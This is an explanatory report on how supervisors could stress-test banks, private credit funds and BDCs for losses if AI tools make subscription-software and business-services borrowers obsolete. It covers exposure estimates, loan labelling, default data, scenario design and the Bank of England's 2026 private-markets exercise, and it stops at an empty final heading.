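# Stress testing the financial system for AI-driven sectoral obsolescence

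## What a stress test does and why obsolescence is a different kind of shock

A stress test calculates what a specified bad scenario, usually a deep recession, would do to the balance sheets of one or more institutions. Bank supervisors made these tests routine after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. In many countries, supervisors use the results to help decide how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

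Sectoral obsolescence is a lasting loss of demand or pricing power across an industry because a new technology does its work more cheaply. Lenders and supervisors now have to consider whether generative AI could cause it. The main worry is software companies, many of which have borrowed heavily against subscription income that AI tools may undercut.

### The four steps of a test, and one bank against a system

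A test starts with a scenario, a path for output, unemployment, interest rates and asset prices over the next two or three years. The Basel Committee, through which national bank supervisors agree common standards, advises that a scenario should be severe but plausible. The supervisor then estimates how many borrowers would stop paying on that path and how much their assets would still be worth. These estimates give the lender's losses, which the supervisor sets against its earnings and capital. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026) uses the term "hurdle rate" for the level of capital the lender should still have at the end. The last step is the lenders' reaction. A lender that has lost money may refuse new loans, cancel credit lines or sell assets, each of which hurts somebody else.

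Most official tests do little with the last step. According to *Macroprudential Stress-Test Models* (Aikman, Beale and colleagues, 2023), the typical supervisory test centres on the first, direct hit to each bank's profit and capital. That is enough to judge whether a particular bank is sound, but not whether the financial system is, because losses spread between institutions. The survey describes three ways this happens: a borrower defaults and leaves its lender short of money; a lender in trouble withdraws funding from borrowers who were fine; or an institution sells assets in a hurry and pushes down the price of similar assets that others hold. Foulger (2024), in *The SWES*, a speech on a Bank of England exercise, stressed that reactions that make sense for each firm can together endanger all of them.

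That exercise was a system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), in which banks and nonbanks report how they would act in the same scenario. A nonbank is a financial institution that lends or invests without taking deposits, such as a fund, an insurer or a pension fund. The Bank of England is now running a second SWES, on private markets, with more than 40 participants. Each firm models a prolonged global downturn and reports what it would do. The Bank adds the answers together, tells the firms how the others behaved, and lets them revise. It does not grade individual firms.

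### Expected loss

The arithmetic behind the lender's losses is short. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2025) applies it to most types of loan:

Expected loss = PD × LGD × EAD

Probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a stated period. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the lender does not recover. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower owes when it defaults. For an ordinary loan, this is the outstanding balance. For a credit line, the Federal Reserve adds part of the undrawn amount, because firms in trouble tend to draw on their lines before they fail.

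Suppose a lender holds 100 loans of $1 million each, with a PD of 5% over the year and an LGD of 50%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $2.5 million. If a bad scenario triples the PD to 15%, the expected loss rises to $7.5 million. If the LGD also rises to 70%, the loss is $10.5 million. PD and LGD usually move together, so the Federal Reserve's model for corporate loans projects LGD from PD. An LGD of 50% is a realistic starting point, since the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted that value from past recoveries for one class of loans in its 2026 test.

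### Private credit and the companies that use it

Private credit means loans that investment funds and other nonbanks make to companies and hold instead of trading. A manager raises money from insurers, pension funds and other investors, lends it out for several years and passes on the interest. *The global drivers of private credit* (Avalos, Doerr and Pinter, 2025) found that private credit is larger where interest rates are lower, bank regulation is stricter and banks are less efficient. Banks are still involved. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reports that they lend to the funds, mostly through credit lines. The FSB also notes that some managers own insurers, which invest in the managers' funds.

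Many of the borrowers belong to private equity firms, which raise money from investors to buy whole companies and usually borrow a large part of the price. The company that is bought owes this debt and must pay the interest from its earnings. According to the Bank of England, such companies in Britain get over 80% of their debt from private credit, high-yield bonds and leveraged loans (loans to firms that already owe a lot), compared with 30% for companies overall.

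Several kinds of vehicle hold the loans, including business development companies (BDCs), which are US funds that lend to small and mid-sized firms. BDCs must disclose each of their loans every quarter, which makes them the best public source of information on private credit. Investors in a BDC listed on a stock exchange get out by selling their shares to someone else. Many unlisted BDCs are semi-liquid funds, which hold illiquid loans but let investors withdraw periodically, usually up to 5% of the fund a quarter. The price of a withdrawal depends on the fund's net asset value (NAV), which is the stated value of its assets minus its debts. Because the loans hardly trade, their stated value is largely the manager's estimate.

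A collateralised loan obligation (CLO) buys company loans and funds them with debt in layers of differing risk. Loan payments go to the top layer first, so the bottom layer takes the first losses, and its investors earn the most in good years.

Payment in kind (PIK) is interest that a borrower pays by adding to its debt instead of in cash. At 10% a year, a $45 million loan grows to about $60 million after three years of PIK.

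A loan of that size might go to a software firm with $10 million of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which lenders use as a proxy for the cash available to pay debt. If a buyer would pay ten times EBITDA for the whole firm, debt and equity together, its enterprise value is $100 million, and its loan-to-value, debt divided by enterprise value, is 45%. At 10% interest, the firm owes $4.5 million a year, so its interest coverage, EBITDA divided by interest due, is 2.2. If coverage fell below 1, the firm could not pay its interest from earnings.

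Software looked close to ideal by these measures. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) explains that direct lenders liked the sector because customers paid by subscription and mostly renewed, margins were high and the firms needed little capital. Software firms also have few buildings or machines to pledge, but private credit funds were willing to lend against cash flows and intangible assets. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) argues that this lending helped pay for the shift to digital business after 2020. Lenders' appetite has since weakened. In October, *Private Credit* (Vukelj, 2026) reported that direct lending to software firms owned by private equity was declining, with a few exceptions.

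The collateral for this kind of lending is the business itself. If customers cancel their subscriptions, the business loses the income that pays the interest, and the collateral loses its value at the same time.

### When the revenue does not come back

A recession takes revenue away for a while. To see how much the "for a while" is worth to a lender, take the same software firm and treat its EBITDA as cash for whoever owns the firm. A simple valuation formula is

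V = C / (r + d)

where C is next year's cash, r the yearly return a buyer demands and d the rate at which the cash shrinks each year after that. With C at $10 million, r at 10% and no shrinkage, V is the $100 million above.

Suppose a recession halves the firm's earnings for two years, and they then recover in full. The owner loses $5 million in each of the two years, and the value of the firm drops only to about $91 million. Interest coverage falls to 1.1, which is uncomfortable, but the loan is still good, so a sensible lender waits.

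Under obsolescence, earnings halve and then keep shrinking by 10% a year. The formula now gives a value of $5 million / 0.2, or $25 million. Coverage in the first year is 1.1, just as in the recession, so a lender reading that year's accounts could not tell the two cases apart. Coverage then falls to 1.0 in the second year and 0.9 in the third, when the firm can no longer pay its interest from earnings. By then the firm is worth about $20 million against a debt of $45 million, so the lender loses more than half the loan. PIK interest can make the loss larger. It suits a firm that will recover, because the restored business can support the larger debt. Here the debt would grow to $60 million while the firm went on shrinking, unless the managers used the cash they saved to rebuild the product.

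How far AI will push real firms down the second path is disputed. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren describe two ways it can cut a software company's income. An AI tool can do the product's job for less money, so customers leave. Or cheaper programming can let in new competitors, and the incumbent adds AI to its own product and keeps its customers at a thinner margin. The difference matters to a lender because, in the example, a firm whose earnings halve once and then hold steady is worth $50 million, which still just covers the loan. The three economists also allow that the threat to software may be overstated. The first drop in earnings therefore matters less than what happens after it, which is what lenders know least about.

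### Losses in one industry, in a growing economy

Lenders protect themselves by spreading their money over many borrowers, which works when the borrowers fail for separate reasons. In the earlier example of 100 loans with a 5% PD, the expected number of defaults is five. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than ten is about 1 in 90. If either all the borrowers default or none do, the expected number is still five, but there is a 1 in 20 chance of losing every borrower at once. The expected-loss formula gives $2.5 million in both cases. Software firms facing the same AI tools are somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has a good estimate of how closely their defaults are linked.

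Spreading software loans across several funds may not protect an investor much either. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren point out that software companies commonly borrow from many BDCs at once, so a shock to the sector would hit many portfolios together. But a shock confined to one industry leaves a diversified lender's other loans alone, whereas a recession affects nearly all of them. A bank with a modest share of its loans in software could withstand losing that entire share more easily than an ordinary recession. The danger is greatest for specialised funds and for institutions with large claims on them.

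The rest of the economy may even be doing well at the time, perhaps because of the same technology. That would help, since healthy firms elsewhere keep paying their debts and can hire the people whom software companies dismiss. But with the economy growing, central banks may not cut interest rates as they tend to in a recession. Private credit loans generally carry a floating rate, a fixed margin above a benchmark, so those cuts lower borrowers' interest bills just when their revenue falls.

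The models are also poorly suited to a shock that arrives while the economy is growing. Adverse scenarios normally simulate a broad downturn in the economy and financial markets, according to *Conducting Microprudential Bank Stress Tests*, guidance from SEACEN, a training centre for Asian central banks. The Federal Reserve starts with a probability of default (PD) for each corporate borrower and projects it through the scenario using GDP growth, unemployment, the yield on medium-grade corporate bonds and the ten-year Treasury yield. Staff estimate the equations separately by industry, so software PDs can react more or less strongly than retail PDs, but only to those national variables. If AI bankrupted a large part of the software industry while GDP rose and unemployment stayed low, the inputs and the projected PDs would barely change. A fall in the market value of listed software firms would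 raise their starting PDs, but slowly, because these are long-run averages.

### A short and mild history

The Federal Reserve fits its equations to past changes in default risk, and many of the large changes came in recessions. Cases in which an industry became obsolete while the economy grew are rarer, and the record is especially limited for software. Loans from private credit funds to firms selling software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, when they made up 19% of all direct loans, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Nearly all of this lending therefore dates from a decade in which subscription software prospered, and a probability of default (PD) estimated from it would mostly reflect those good years.

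Current payment records also lag. A company that loses customers this year may keep paying interest for some time, from savings or in kind. The Federal Reserve's model counts a corporate loan as in default once it is 90 days past due or the bank has stopped accruing interest on it, and a borrower that pays in kind under its contract is not past due.

Supervisors can still run a test. The Basel Committee accepts scenarios with no historical basis when supervisors find new vulnerabilities or when the data contain no severe crisis. It also accepts expert adjustments to model results if the bank or supervisor documents and defends them. Another option is a reverse stress test, which starts from a bad outcome, such as a lender's failure, and looks for scenarios that would produce it. The supervisor then calculates what share of software revenue AI would have to destroy to produce that outcome,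 without having to guess how likely such a loss is. The method is still rare in bank credit risk. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) found that existing work typically leaves out both changes in probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD) and the rules on bank capital.

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test covers banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, but not private credit funds. Mannix (2026) wrote in *The SaaSpocalypse shows private markets need risk models*, a June opinion piece for the trade publication Risk.net, that investors had little idea how bad the losses in private credit would be. Regulators need to know whether anyone can model an industry's obsolescence well enough to test its lenders, and with what data. Default histories will not be enough. The model would also need data on what each borrower sells,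 how quickly its customers could leave, what it owes, and who would bear the loss.

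## Who has lent to software firms and other exposed businesses

About a third of private credit funds have lent to subscription-software firms, according to the BIS, which puts this lending at over $500 billion, or 19% of all direct loans. The percentage is more reliable than the dollar amount, because together they imply about $2.6 trillion of direct loans, well above other official estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Private Credit and Leveraged Loan Markets* (2026) shows about $1.4 trillion of private credit debt at privately held US companies in early 2026. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) gives a range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion for the main markets worldwide at the end of 2024, using a narrow definition that covers only loans negotiated privately with medium-sized companies. If the Federal Reserve's total is right and the 19% share holds, US software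 loans come to about $270 billion, roughly half the BIS figure. A supervisor choosing between the two BIS figures should probably use the share and apply it to whichever total fits the lenders in the test.

### Loans from BDCs

The numbers for BDCs are firmer because BDCs list every loan. Avalos and colleagues took those lists for 2015 to 2025 from the data company PitchBook, covering about 18,000 borrowers, and identified software firms by PitchBook's industry codes. At the end of 2025, BDCs had lent these firms around $115 billion, about a fifth of all BDC lending. The growth in this lending came from new loans, not from managers marking up old ones.

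Most of the borrowers are mid-sized companies, not large listed groups. About three quarters of the money went to makers of general-purpose products, such as productivity, workflow and automation tools, which AI tools can replace most directly.

BDCs make about a fifth of US direct loans. Avalos and colleagues put the software share of BDC lending at 21% and judge that other direct lenders have a similar share. The 19% figure for direct lending as a whole supports this judgement, but outsiders cannot check it because most other funds don't publish lists of their loans.

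BDC lending to software firms is concentrated among a few large lenders, and many of the loans go to borrowers that several BDCs share. Firms with at least seven BDC lenders now receive about 60% of BDC software lending, up from less than 10% in 2015. The five largest BDC lenders hold about 37% of the software loans, or about $43 billion, and the ten largest hold more than half. If a large software borrower fails, at least seven BDCs may therefore have to write down its loans in the same quarter, and a handful of them would bear most of the losses.

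### Labels that hide software loans

All these figures depend on which companies are counted as software companies. Bloomberg News reviewed thousands of holdings at seven large BDCs and found at least 250 investments, worth more than $9 billion, that one or more of the BDCs had not labelled as software, even though other lenders, the private equity owners or the companies themselves described the businesses as software firms (*Private Credit's Software Bet Is Even Bigger Than It Appears*, 2026, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives). For example, Golub classifies Restaurant365, which sells back-office software to restaurants, under food products, while Ares classifies it under software. Apollo classifies Kaseya, which sells IT management software, under specialty retail.

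This need not be concealment. Some BDCs sort companies by the customers they serve and others by what they make. Blue Owl does both: its largest listed BDC has at least four companies under headings such as chemicals and business services, and its technology fund calls the same four software. (That also means that a borrower with seven BDC lenders may have fewer than seven managers watching it.)

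If a supervisor ran a stress test that cut the revenue of every borrower labelled as software, the cut would apply to Restaurant365 in Ares's portfolio but not in Golub's, because only Ares gives the company that label. The two lenders would then report different results for claims on the same company.

The data company Octus tried to avoid relying on the labels. In *Octus Private Credit Software Analysis Reveals Almost 30% Exposure to BDCs*, Wang and Fischer looked at what each borrower sells, partly with the help of AI, and counted every company that delivers its main service through software. These companies made up 29% of BDC investments in September 2025. On about $550 billion of BDC assets, the gap between that share and the BIS economists' figure is roughly $45 billion. Fischer repeated the count for March 2026 in *Private Credit Software Exposure Hits 32% in Octus’ Q1’26 BDC Portfolio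 Analysis* and got 32%, but part of the rise may come from the larger sample, which had 175 portfolios instead of 155.

| Who counted | Loans covered | Software share | Date | How they identified software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | All direct loans | 19% | End of 2025 | Firms selling software by subscription |
| Avalos and colleagues | BDC loans | 21% | End of 2025 | A data company's industry codes |
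| Wang and Fischer | BDC investments | 29% | September 2025 | What each company sells |
| Fischer | BDC investments | 32% | March 2026 | What each company sells |

A wide count includes firms that AI may hardly affect. The Octus rule classes a company that runs hospital billing through its own software as a software firm, but a hospital might find that software much harder to replace than a tool for writing marketing copy. The higher figure is the better upper limit for a stress test, but it gives little indication of how much of the lending is at risk.

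Lenders' own statements differ even more. The president of Apollo said in February that software made up roughly 40% of private credit to companies owned by private equity firms. According to Vukelj, who uses figures from the data service LCD, software's share of each year's new direct lending to such companies recently peaked at 27%, in 2020 and 2022.

### Exposed businesses outside software

Technology, which includes software, is the second-largest sector in BDC portfolios, with nearly $140 billion, or about a quarter of BDC loans. The largest is business services, which Avalos and colleagues note AI might also hurt. They give no amount for business services, but it must be more than technology's.

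The "business services" label covers very different companies. It can include staffing agencies, call centres, marketing agencies and firms that handle other companies' payroll or claims processing. It can also include software firms. Sixth Street, for example, uses it for Pricefx, which sells pricing software and counts Sixth Street among its main lenders. Insurance brokers usually appear under insurance or financial services instead. Many of these businesses charge for people who find, match or process information, which AI tools can do increasingly cheaply.

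A staffing agency's finances differ from a software firm's. It spends most of its revenue on wages, so it can cut costs quickly when customers leave. But it has few long subscriptions, so customers can leave faster. A supervisor could not simply reuse a software scenario for it.

The BDC figures do not break business services down by what the firms sell. A stress test of software alone would cover about a fifth of BDC loans, while one that added all of business services would cover nearly half or more. The true exposure is somewhere in that range, and narrowing it would require examining the companies one by one, as Octus did for software.

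### Who lends to the lenders

Private credit funds borrow as well, so their creditors and investors share the risk on the software loans. Banks and others had lent US private credit funds and BDCs an estimated $410 billion to $540 billion at the end of 2024, according to *Measuring Counterparty Exposures to Private Credit* (Berg and Lee, 2026), a brief from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Private funds reported about $215 billion of borrowing on Form PF, a confidential form that fund advisers send to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But many funds' total assets exceeded their net assets by much more than the debt they reported, so Berg and Lee set an upper limit of $345 billion on the private funds' borrowing. BDCs reported another $195 billion in their public accounts.

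If a fifth of the funds' loans went to software firms, between $80 billion and $110 billion of this lending ultimately depends on software borrowers. That is a rough average, and the funds' debt is spread very unevenly. The median private fund hardly borrows, but 104 funds have about $100 billion of assets and only $19 billion of net assets. If those assets lost a fifth of their value, the funds' investors would have nothing left and their creditors would start to lose money. Form PF filings are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether any of the 104 specialise in software.

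Banks provide most of the money. The largest US banks, which report individual loans to the Federal Reserve for its stress tests, had committed $123 billion to private credit funds and business development companies (BDCs) at the end of 2024 and paid out $74 billion of it. The commitments equal about 8% of those banks' Tier 1 capital, their core loss-absorbing capital. Berg and Lee think the BDC portion is an undercount because BDCs often borrow through separate legal entities that a search by name misses. On average, the banks estimate a 1.3% probability of default and a 32% loss given default on these loans, which implies an expected loss of about 0.4% a year, or around $300 million on the amount paid out. Berg and Lee suggest that the default probabilities may be low because the collateral is a pool of loans to many industries. This argument is reasonable for a general fund but weak for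 one that lends mainly to technology companies.

The FSB counted around $220 billion in drawn and undrawn bank credit lines to private credit funds worldwide, and noted that commercial data suggest the total is more than twice that. It also found that banks give credit lines directly to companies that borrow from these funds. A bank can therefore have lent both to a software firm and to the fund that lends to it, and a stress test that covers only one of these loans will miss part of the bank's exposure.

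Some collateralized loan obligations (CLOs) buy loans to smaller companies. Software made up 19% of their portfolios, according to an S&P Global Ratings count cited in Advisor Perspectives' *Private Credit Should Worry About a Singularity in Software Debt* (2026). Other CLOs buy syndicated loans, which banks arrange and sell to many investors. EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall Nears* (2026) puts software at 12% to 13% of the US syndicated loan market of about $1.53 trillion, which would be about $190 billion.

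Insurers and pension funds are exposed mostly as investors. Of the $997 billion in net assets that Berg and Lee traced in private credit funds, pension funds owned about 30% (roughly $300 billion) and insurers 11% (roughly $110 billion). These figures exclude the loans and CLO debt that insurers buy directly. Investors had also promised a further $312 billion that the funds can call when needed, of which pension funds owe about $100 billion and insurers $29 billion. ThinkAdvisor's *Insurers Have Promised Private Credit Funds $90B* (2026) gives a much larger number for insurers, apparently because it treats the $29 billion in the OFR chart as 29%. None of these claims should be added to the BIS's $500 billion, because they would be repaid from the funds' loans.

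### The sell-off of 2025–26

Software share prices moved long before the loans did. The BIS economists found that software stocks fell by almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. Much of the fall followed the launch of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's AI tool for office work. Investors feared that customers would use such tools to build their own software and cancel their subscriptions. An S&P index of software and services companies fell for seven trading days running and lost about $1 trillion in value between 28 January and early February, according to 金融界's *AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力* (2026), a Chinese financial report.

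The shares of listed BDCs fell by about 10% on average from October to February. *Chronicles of an Allocator*, published by CAIA, an association of investment analysts, puts their discount to NAV at about 17%, close to the low of June 2022. For a BDC that has borrowed one dollar for each dollar of its shareholders' money, a 17% discount would correspond to loans worth 8.5% less than stated. If the whole gap came from software, which makes up a fifth of the portfolio, those loans would have to be worth over 40% less than stated. That seems too much for loans that were nearly all still paying, so investors were probably also worried about other things, such as fees, dividends and withdrawals from funds.

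BDC managers' own valuations of their software loans barely moved at first. Wang and Fischer found that BDCs valued these loans at 97.8% of face value on average in September 2025 and marked about 6% of them below 90%. Fischer's March 2026 figure for that share was 8.4%. He also found that the prices of BDCs' loans had fallen less than those in the syndicated market, and that managers had cut the value of their shares in software companies more sharply than the value of their loans. Shareholders usually take losses before lenders do, so more write-downs of loans could follow.

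### Two BIS findings that seem to disagree

The March BIS box and the July bulletin appear to contradict each other. In March, BIS economists reported that shares of software-heavy BDCs had underperformed those of other BDCs by about 5 percentage points since October. In July, Avalos and colleagues reported that investors put no discount on software-heavy BDCs.

The March comparison measured changes in share prices, while the July one measured price/dividend ratios, or how much investors pay for each dollar of yearly dividends. Suppose a software-heavy BDC trades at 10.5 times its dividend and another BDC at 10 times. The first BDC's share price then falls by 12% and the second's by 7%. The software-heavy BDC has done 5 points worse, yet both now trade at about 9.3 times their dividends. A cut in the software-heavy BDC's dividend would also hide the difference.

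The comparisons also group BDCs differently. According to CAIA, the March comparison splits them at the median exposure to subscription software. Avalos and colleagues compared the top and bottom thirds, with 17 BDCs in each, ranked by software exposure in 2020. Much of the lending came after that, so some BDCs' rankings have probably changed.

The most important difference between the July bulletin and the March box may be timing. The bulletin's loan data and its account of software valuations go no later than the end of 2025, whereas the box covers the sharp falls of early 2026. *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* (2026), from the financial index company MSCI, attributes the fall in listed BDCs in the first week of February to a 6% repricing of the risk on software borrowers rather than a general scare about private credit. The most likely explanation is that investors hardly distinguished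 between BDCs until the end of 2025 and then began to.

### Did lenders charge enough?

As of late 2025, BDCs charged software firms, other technology firms and the rest of their borrowers about the same spread, the margin over the benchmark interest rate. Avalos and colleagues ran a regression on about 152,000 observations of technology loans and found no difference in spread between software and other technology borrowers after controlling for the date, the lender, the type of investment, and the size and length of the loan. Spreads had also been falling, fastest on new loans. Less than 1% of software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than in the rest of the portfolios.

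Similar loan pricing across industries may reflect BDCs looking for borrowers with the same level of risk, in which case a sound software firm and a sound dental chain should pay the same. Or the threat from AI may be smaller than people think. A more worrying possibility is that lenders had so much money to place that competition weakened their standards, and they stopped charging for differences in risk. In that case, a shock would hit many loans together, and prices would adjust suddenly.

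MSCI found that software companies borrowing from private credit funds had more debt than borrowers in other industries and depended more on future growth, which is some evidence that they were riskier. Equal spreads would then mean that lenders were undercharging software companies, unless these companies were safer in other ways, as their payment record up to then suggested. That record does not show whether they were safer, because companies tend to miss payments only some time after losing customers, and the spreads were set while the customers were still there.

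Since then lenders have become choosier. In October Vukelj reported that Calero, whose expense-management software lenders did not consider immune to AI, had agreed to pay 6.5 percentage points over the benchmark for a $350 million loan. Two other software firms, Highspot and Seismic, raised more than $600 million for their merger at 4.75 points. Traded software loans have also fallen in price. EconoTimes reports, without giving a source, that their yields rose from around 9% early this year to above 13% in late November. Syndicated borrowers are usually larger than those of private credit funds, so these yields are only a rough guide to what private loans would sell for.

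### Defaults and new lending in late 2026

Private credit defaults have risen this year, but so far not because of software. The rating agency Fitch, which tracks about 1,300 US borrowers, put the default rate for the twelve months to August at a record 6.3% (Noto, 2026, *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*). Healthcare, industrial and manufacturing companies each had a default rate of 9.9%, while the rate for technology software fell from 1.2% in July to 0.6%, the lowest of any industry Fitch covers (杨, *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*).

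The investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which values private loans, reports lower default rates than Fitch, partly because Fitch counts a borrower as having defaulted if it gets more time to repay under stress or switches to paying interest in kind. *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that Houlihan Lokey's rate rose from 0.8% of loan principal in the second quarter to 1.5% in the third. Breaches of covenants, the conditions in a loan contract, made up about 98% of the increase, and lenders end up waiving many of those conditions. Healthcare was again the worst sector, mainly because companies had borrowed too much to buy other companies. Counted by number of borrowers, the third-quarter rate was 3.7%, which is higher because small companies default more often.

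Houlihan Lokey (2026) found in September that software had one of the lowest default rates in its data, and that the median software borrower's EBITDA was 20% higher than when its loan began. This is the best evidence that AI has not yet hurt these borrowers, though it does not rule out a problem among the weakest, which a median would not show. Houlihan Lokey's valuers now also assume lower multiples of EBITDA for software firms than lenders did when they made the loans, so a firm's value can fall even if its earnings have grown.

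PIK interest gives mixed evidence of trouble among borrowers. Across all industries, 11.8% of loans by size paid at least some interest in kind in the second quarter, but most of these had the option from the start. PIK that lender and borrower add later is a better sign of trouble, and it made up only 1.6% of interest. In September 2025, 12.8% of software loans had PIK interest, a higher share than for private credit loans generally, though most of these borrowers had also agreed to it at the outset. Fischer found that the software share fell in early 2026.

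The figures are worse at some large managers. *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (Randall, 2026) reported that loan defaults in funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub were at their highest this summer since at least 2021. *私募信贷风险暗涌* (龙, 2026) summarised the Wall Street Journal analysis of these managers and put the rate at Blue Owl's funds at 2.8%. The problem loans were mainly to healthcare companies and firms hurt by oil prices.

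Software defaults are rare partly because few of the loans have come due. A firm can keep paying interest for years even if no lender would refinance it. Fewer than 10% of BDC software loans mature before 2028, but 35% of the principal falls due in 2028 and 2029. The BDC Oaktree Specialty Lending told investors that the main danger from AI was refinancing rather than immediate default, since private equity owners may stop supporting a company before its results get worse. EconoTimes puts syndicated software loans due in the same two years at about $65 billion, and about $45 billion of that is rated B- or lower, well below investment grade.

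New lending to software firms has already shrunk. Their share of direct lending to companies owned by private equity fell from 22% of volume last year to 15% so far this year, according to LCD figures that Vukelj cites. Most current deals are refinancings and extensions by existing lenders, and market sources told him that new lenders are hard to find. These lenders will therefore probably still own most of the loans when they fall due. Some of the loans are not backed by any earnings, because lenders based the loan size on the borrower's recurring revenue and expected profits to come later. The interest coverage ratio means little for such borrowers, so a supervisor would need to know how much of their subscription revenue will last.

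## How to write a scenario in which AI makes a sector obsolete

A lender cannot calculate results from a list of exposed loans alone, so the supervisor also has to describe what happens to the borrowers each year in enough detail for the lender to model. Because there are so few historical precedents, the scenario writer's own choices will determine much of the result.

### What the writer has to decide

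A scenario first needs to explain how AI harms the sector, because that determines which businesses lose. If AI agents take over the tasks that companies now buy software for, the makers of workflow tools lose customers. So might call centres and payroll processors, which use people to do similar work. If cheap programming lets in new competitors instead, nearly every software firm has to cut its prices, even a hospital billing firm whose customers would find it hard to leave, while call centres are little affected. If a supervisor writes only "AI disrupts software", each lender has to choose its own explanation, and their results can't be meaningfully combined.

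The speed of the decline also affects when a firm fails. If a firm loses 40% of its revenue in one year, it may run out of cash before it can cut its costs. If the same loss takes five years, revenue shrinks by about 10% a year and the firm can reduce its staff along the way. It may then keep paying interest and fail only when its loan falls due and nobody will refinance it. More than a third of BDC software lending falls due in 2028 and 2029, so a two-year test that started now would miss every loan due in 2029.

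How long the shock lasts has the largest effect on what lenders recover. In the earlier example, it was the difference between a software firm worth $91 million and one worth $25 million. Scenarios usually stop after two to five years, but a firm's value in the final year depends on the cash it will earn later. The writer should therefore state what happens after the scenario ends. Otherwise lenders will probably assume a recovery, because their data come from recessions.

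The wider economy affects a firm's ability to service its debt mainly through the floating interest rates on its loans. Suppose the same firm, with $45 million of debt at 10%, loses half its EBITDA and is left with $5 million. If the economy is growing and the central bank leaves rates alone, interest coverage is 1.1. If a recession brings the benchmark rate down by 3.6 percentage points, as in the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, the firm owes $2.9 million a year in interest and coverage is 1.7. If the benchmark rises by three points, as it might in an inflationary slump, coverage is about 0.85 and the firm cannot pay its interest from earnings. So a given loss of earnings is easier to survive in an ordinary recession than in a boom, though a recession would usually reduce earnings further.

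The remaining choice is how severe to make the scenario. A supervisor can check whether a recession scenario is plausible by counting how often GDP has fallen by 4% or more, but there is no such count for obsolescence. Share prices help a little, since another fall in software stocks like that of 2025–26 is plausible. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about future revenue and don't show how it would change from year to year. Running several severities, say revenue losses of 10%, 20% and 40%, and publishing the lenders' losses at each is probably better than defending a single number.

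### Working backwards from a failure

A reverse stress test works back from a bad outcome, so the supervisor doesn't have to choose a severity at the start. The 104 heavily indebted private funds that Berg and Lee studied are a convenient example, because a 19% loss on their assets would leave their investors with nothing.

Suppose a fund with the same proportions loses money only on software loans and recovers half of each loan that defaults. The share of software borrowers that must default to cause a given loss depends heavily on how much of the fund is in software.

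| Software share of the fund | Loss on software loans that wipes out investors | Share of software loans that must default | Yearly default rate, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (the BDC average) | 90% | Impossible at this recovery rate | n/a |
| 60% | 32% | 63% | 18% |
| 100% | 19% | 38% | 9% |

The average fund would survive even if every software borrower defaulted. It would lose 10.5% of its assets, or a little over half of its investors' money. A fund that holds only software loans would fail at a default rate of 9% a year for five years. Fitch's latest rate for software is far lower, but its rates for healthcare, industrial and manufacturing borrowers are already slightly above 9%. These rates are not fully comparable, because Fitch defines default broadly and lenders may recover much more than half of the loans it counts. The table also ignores the interest the fund earns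 in the meantime. Still, a 9% rate looks plausible for an industry in serious decline.

The supervisor works back from the default rate to revenue, using a score for each borrower's exposure to AI and a model of its costs, and then judges whether software revenue could plausibly fall that far. Several scenarios usually lead to the same failure. A fund could also fail after smaller losses if its banks cut its credit lines, or if high interest rates contributed to the failure. A reverse test identifies these combinations, but the supervisor still has to decide which deserve attention.

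### The Bank of England's scenario of June 2026

The official scenario closest to this subject is the one for the Bank of England's second SWES, on private markets. The Bank sent it to 46 banks, insurers, pension funds, endowments and asset managers, which take part voluntarily. The Bank's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) describes the scenario year by year over five years, and the firms also received around 200 numerical paths for variables such as share prices and interest rates.

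In the first year, geopolitical tension breaks up global trade. Energy prices jump and technology hardware components run short. UK inflation peaks at 7%, and share prices fall by about 30% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Investors ask to withdraw money from semi-liquid funds, in some cases more than the funds have offered to pay out.

In the second year of the Bank's scenario, UK GDP falls to its lowest point, 4% below where it started. Bank Rate, the Bank's policy interest rate, peaks at 7%. Risky companies that borrow in sterling pay around 18%, about as much as in the financial crisis. Some large companies owned by private equity firms default, and lenders discover that some borrowers pledged the same asset twice. A large foreign life insurer with many private investments also loses enough money to make people doubt its soundness.

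The recovery over the next three years is weak. UK growth averages 0.7% a year, unemployment peaks at 7.5%, and GDP ends the period 2% below its starting level. Many private loans come due while rates are still high.

The Bank sets separate paths for each sector:

| Sectors | UK revenue, start to year 2 | UK share prices, start to year 2 | Revenue after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, financial services | −20% | −50% | Slow recovery |
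| Industrial, real estate | −20% | −50% | Quicker recovery |
| Consumer discretionary | −20% | −40% | Quicker recovery |
| Consumer staples, health care, materials, telecoms | −10% | −35% | Slow recovery |
| Utilities | +5% | +5% | Slight fall |
| Energy | +15% | +20% | Slight fall |

Technology is therefore among the worst-hit sectors, and one of the two whose revenue takes longest to recover. But the label covers both software and hardware, and a chip supplier that can't get enough parts has a different problem from a software firm with too few customers. Inconsistent labels are also a problem here, because the hospital billing firm could lose 10% of its revenue if it is classed as health care and 20% if it is classed as technology.

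### Why it does not test fast AI progress

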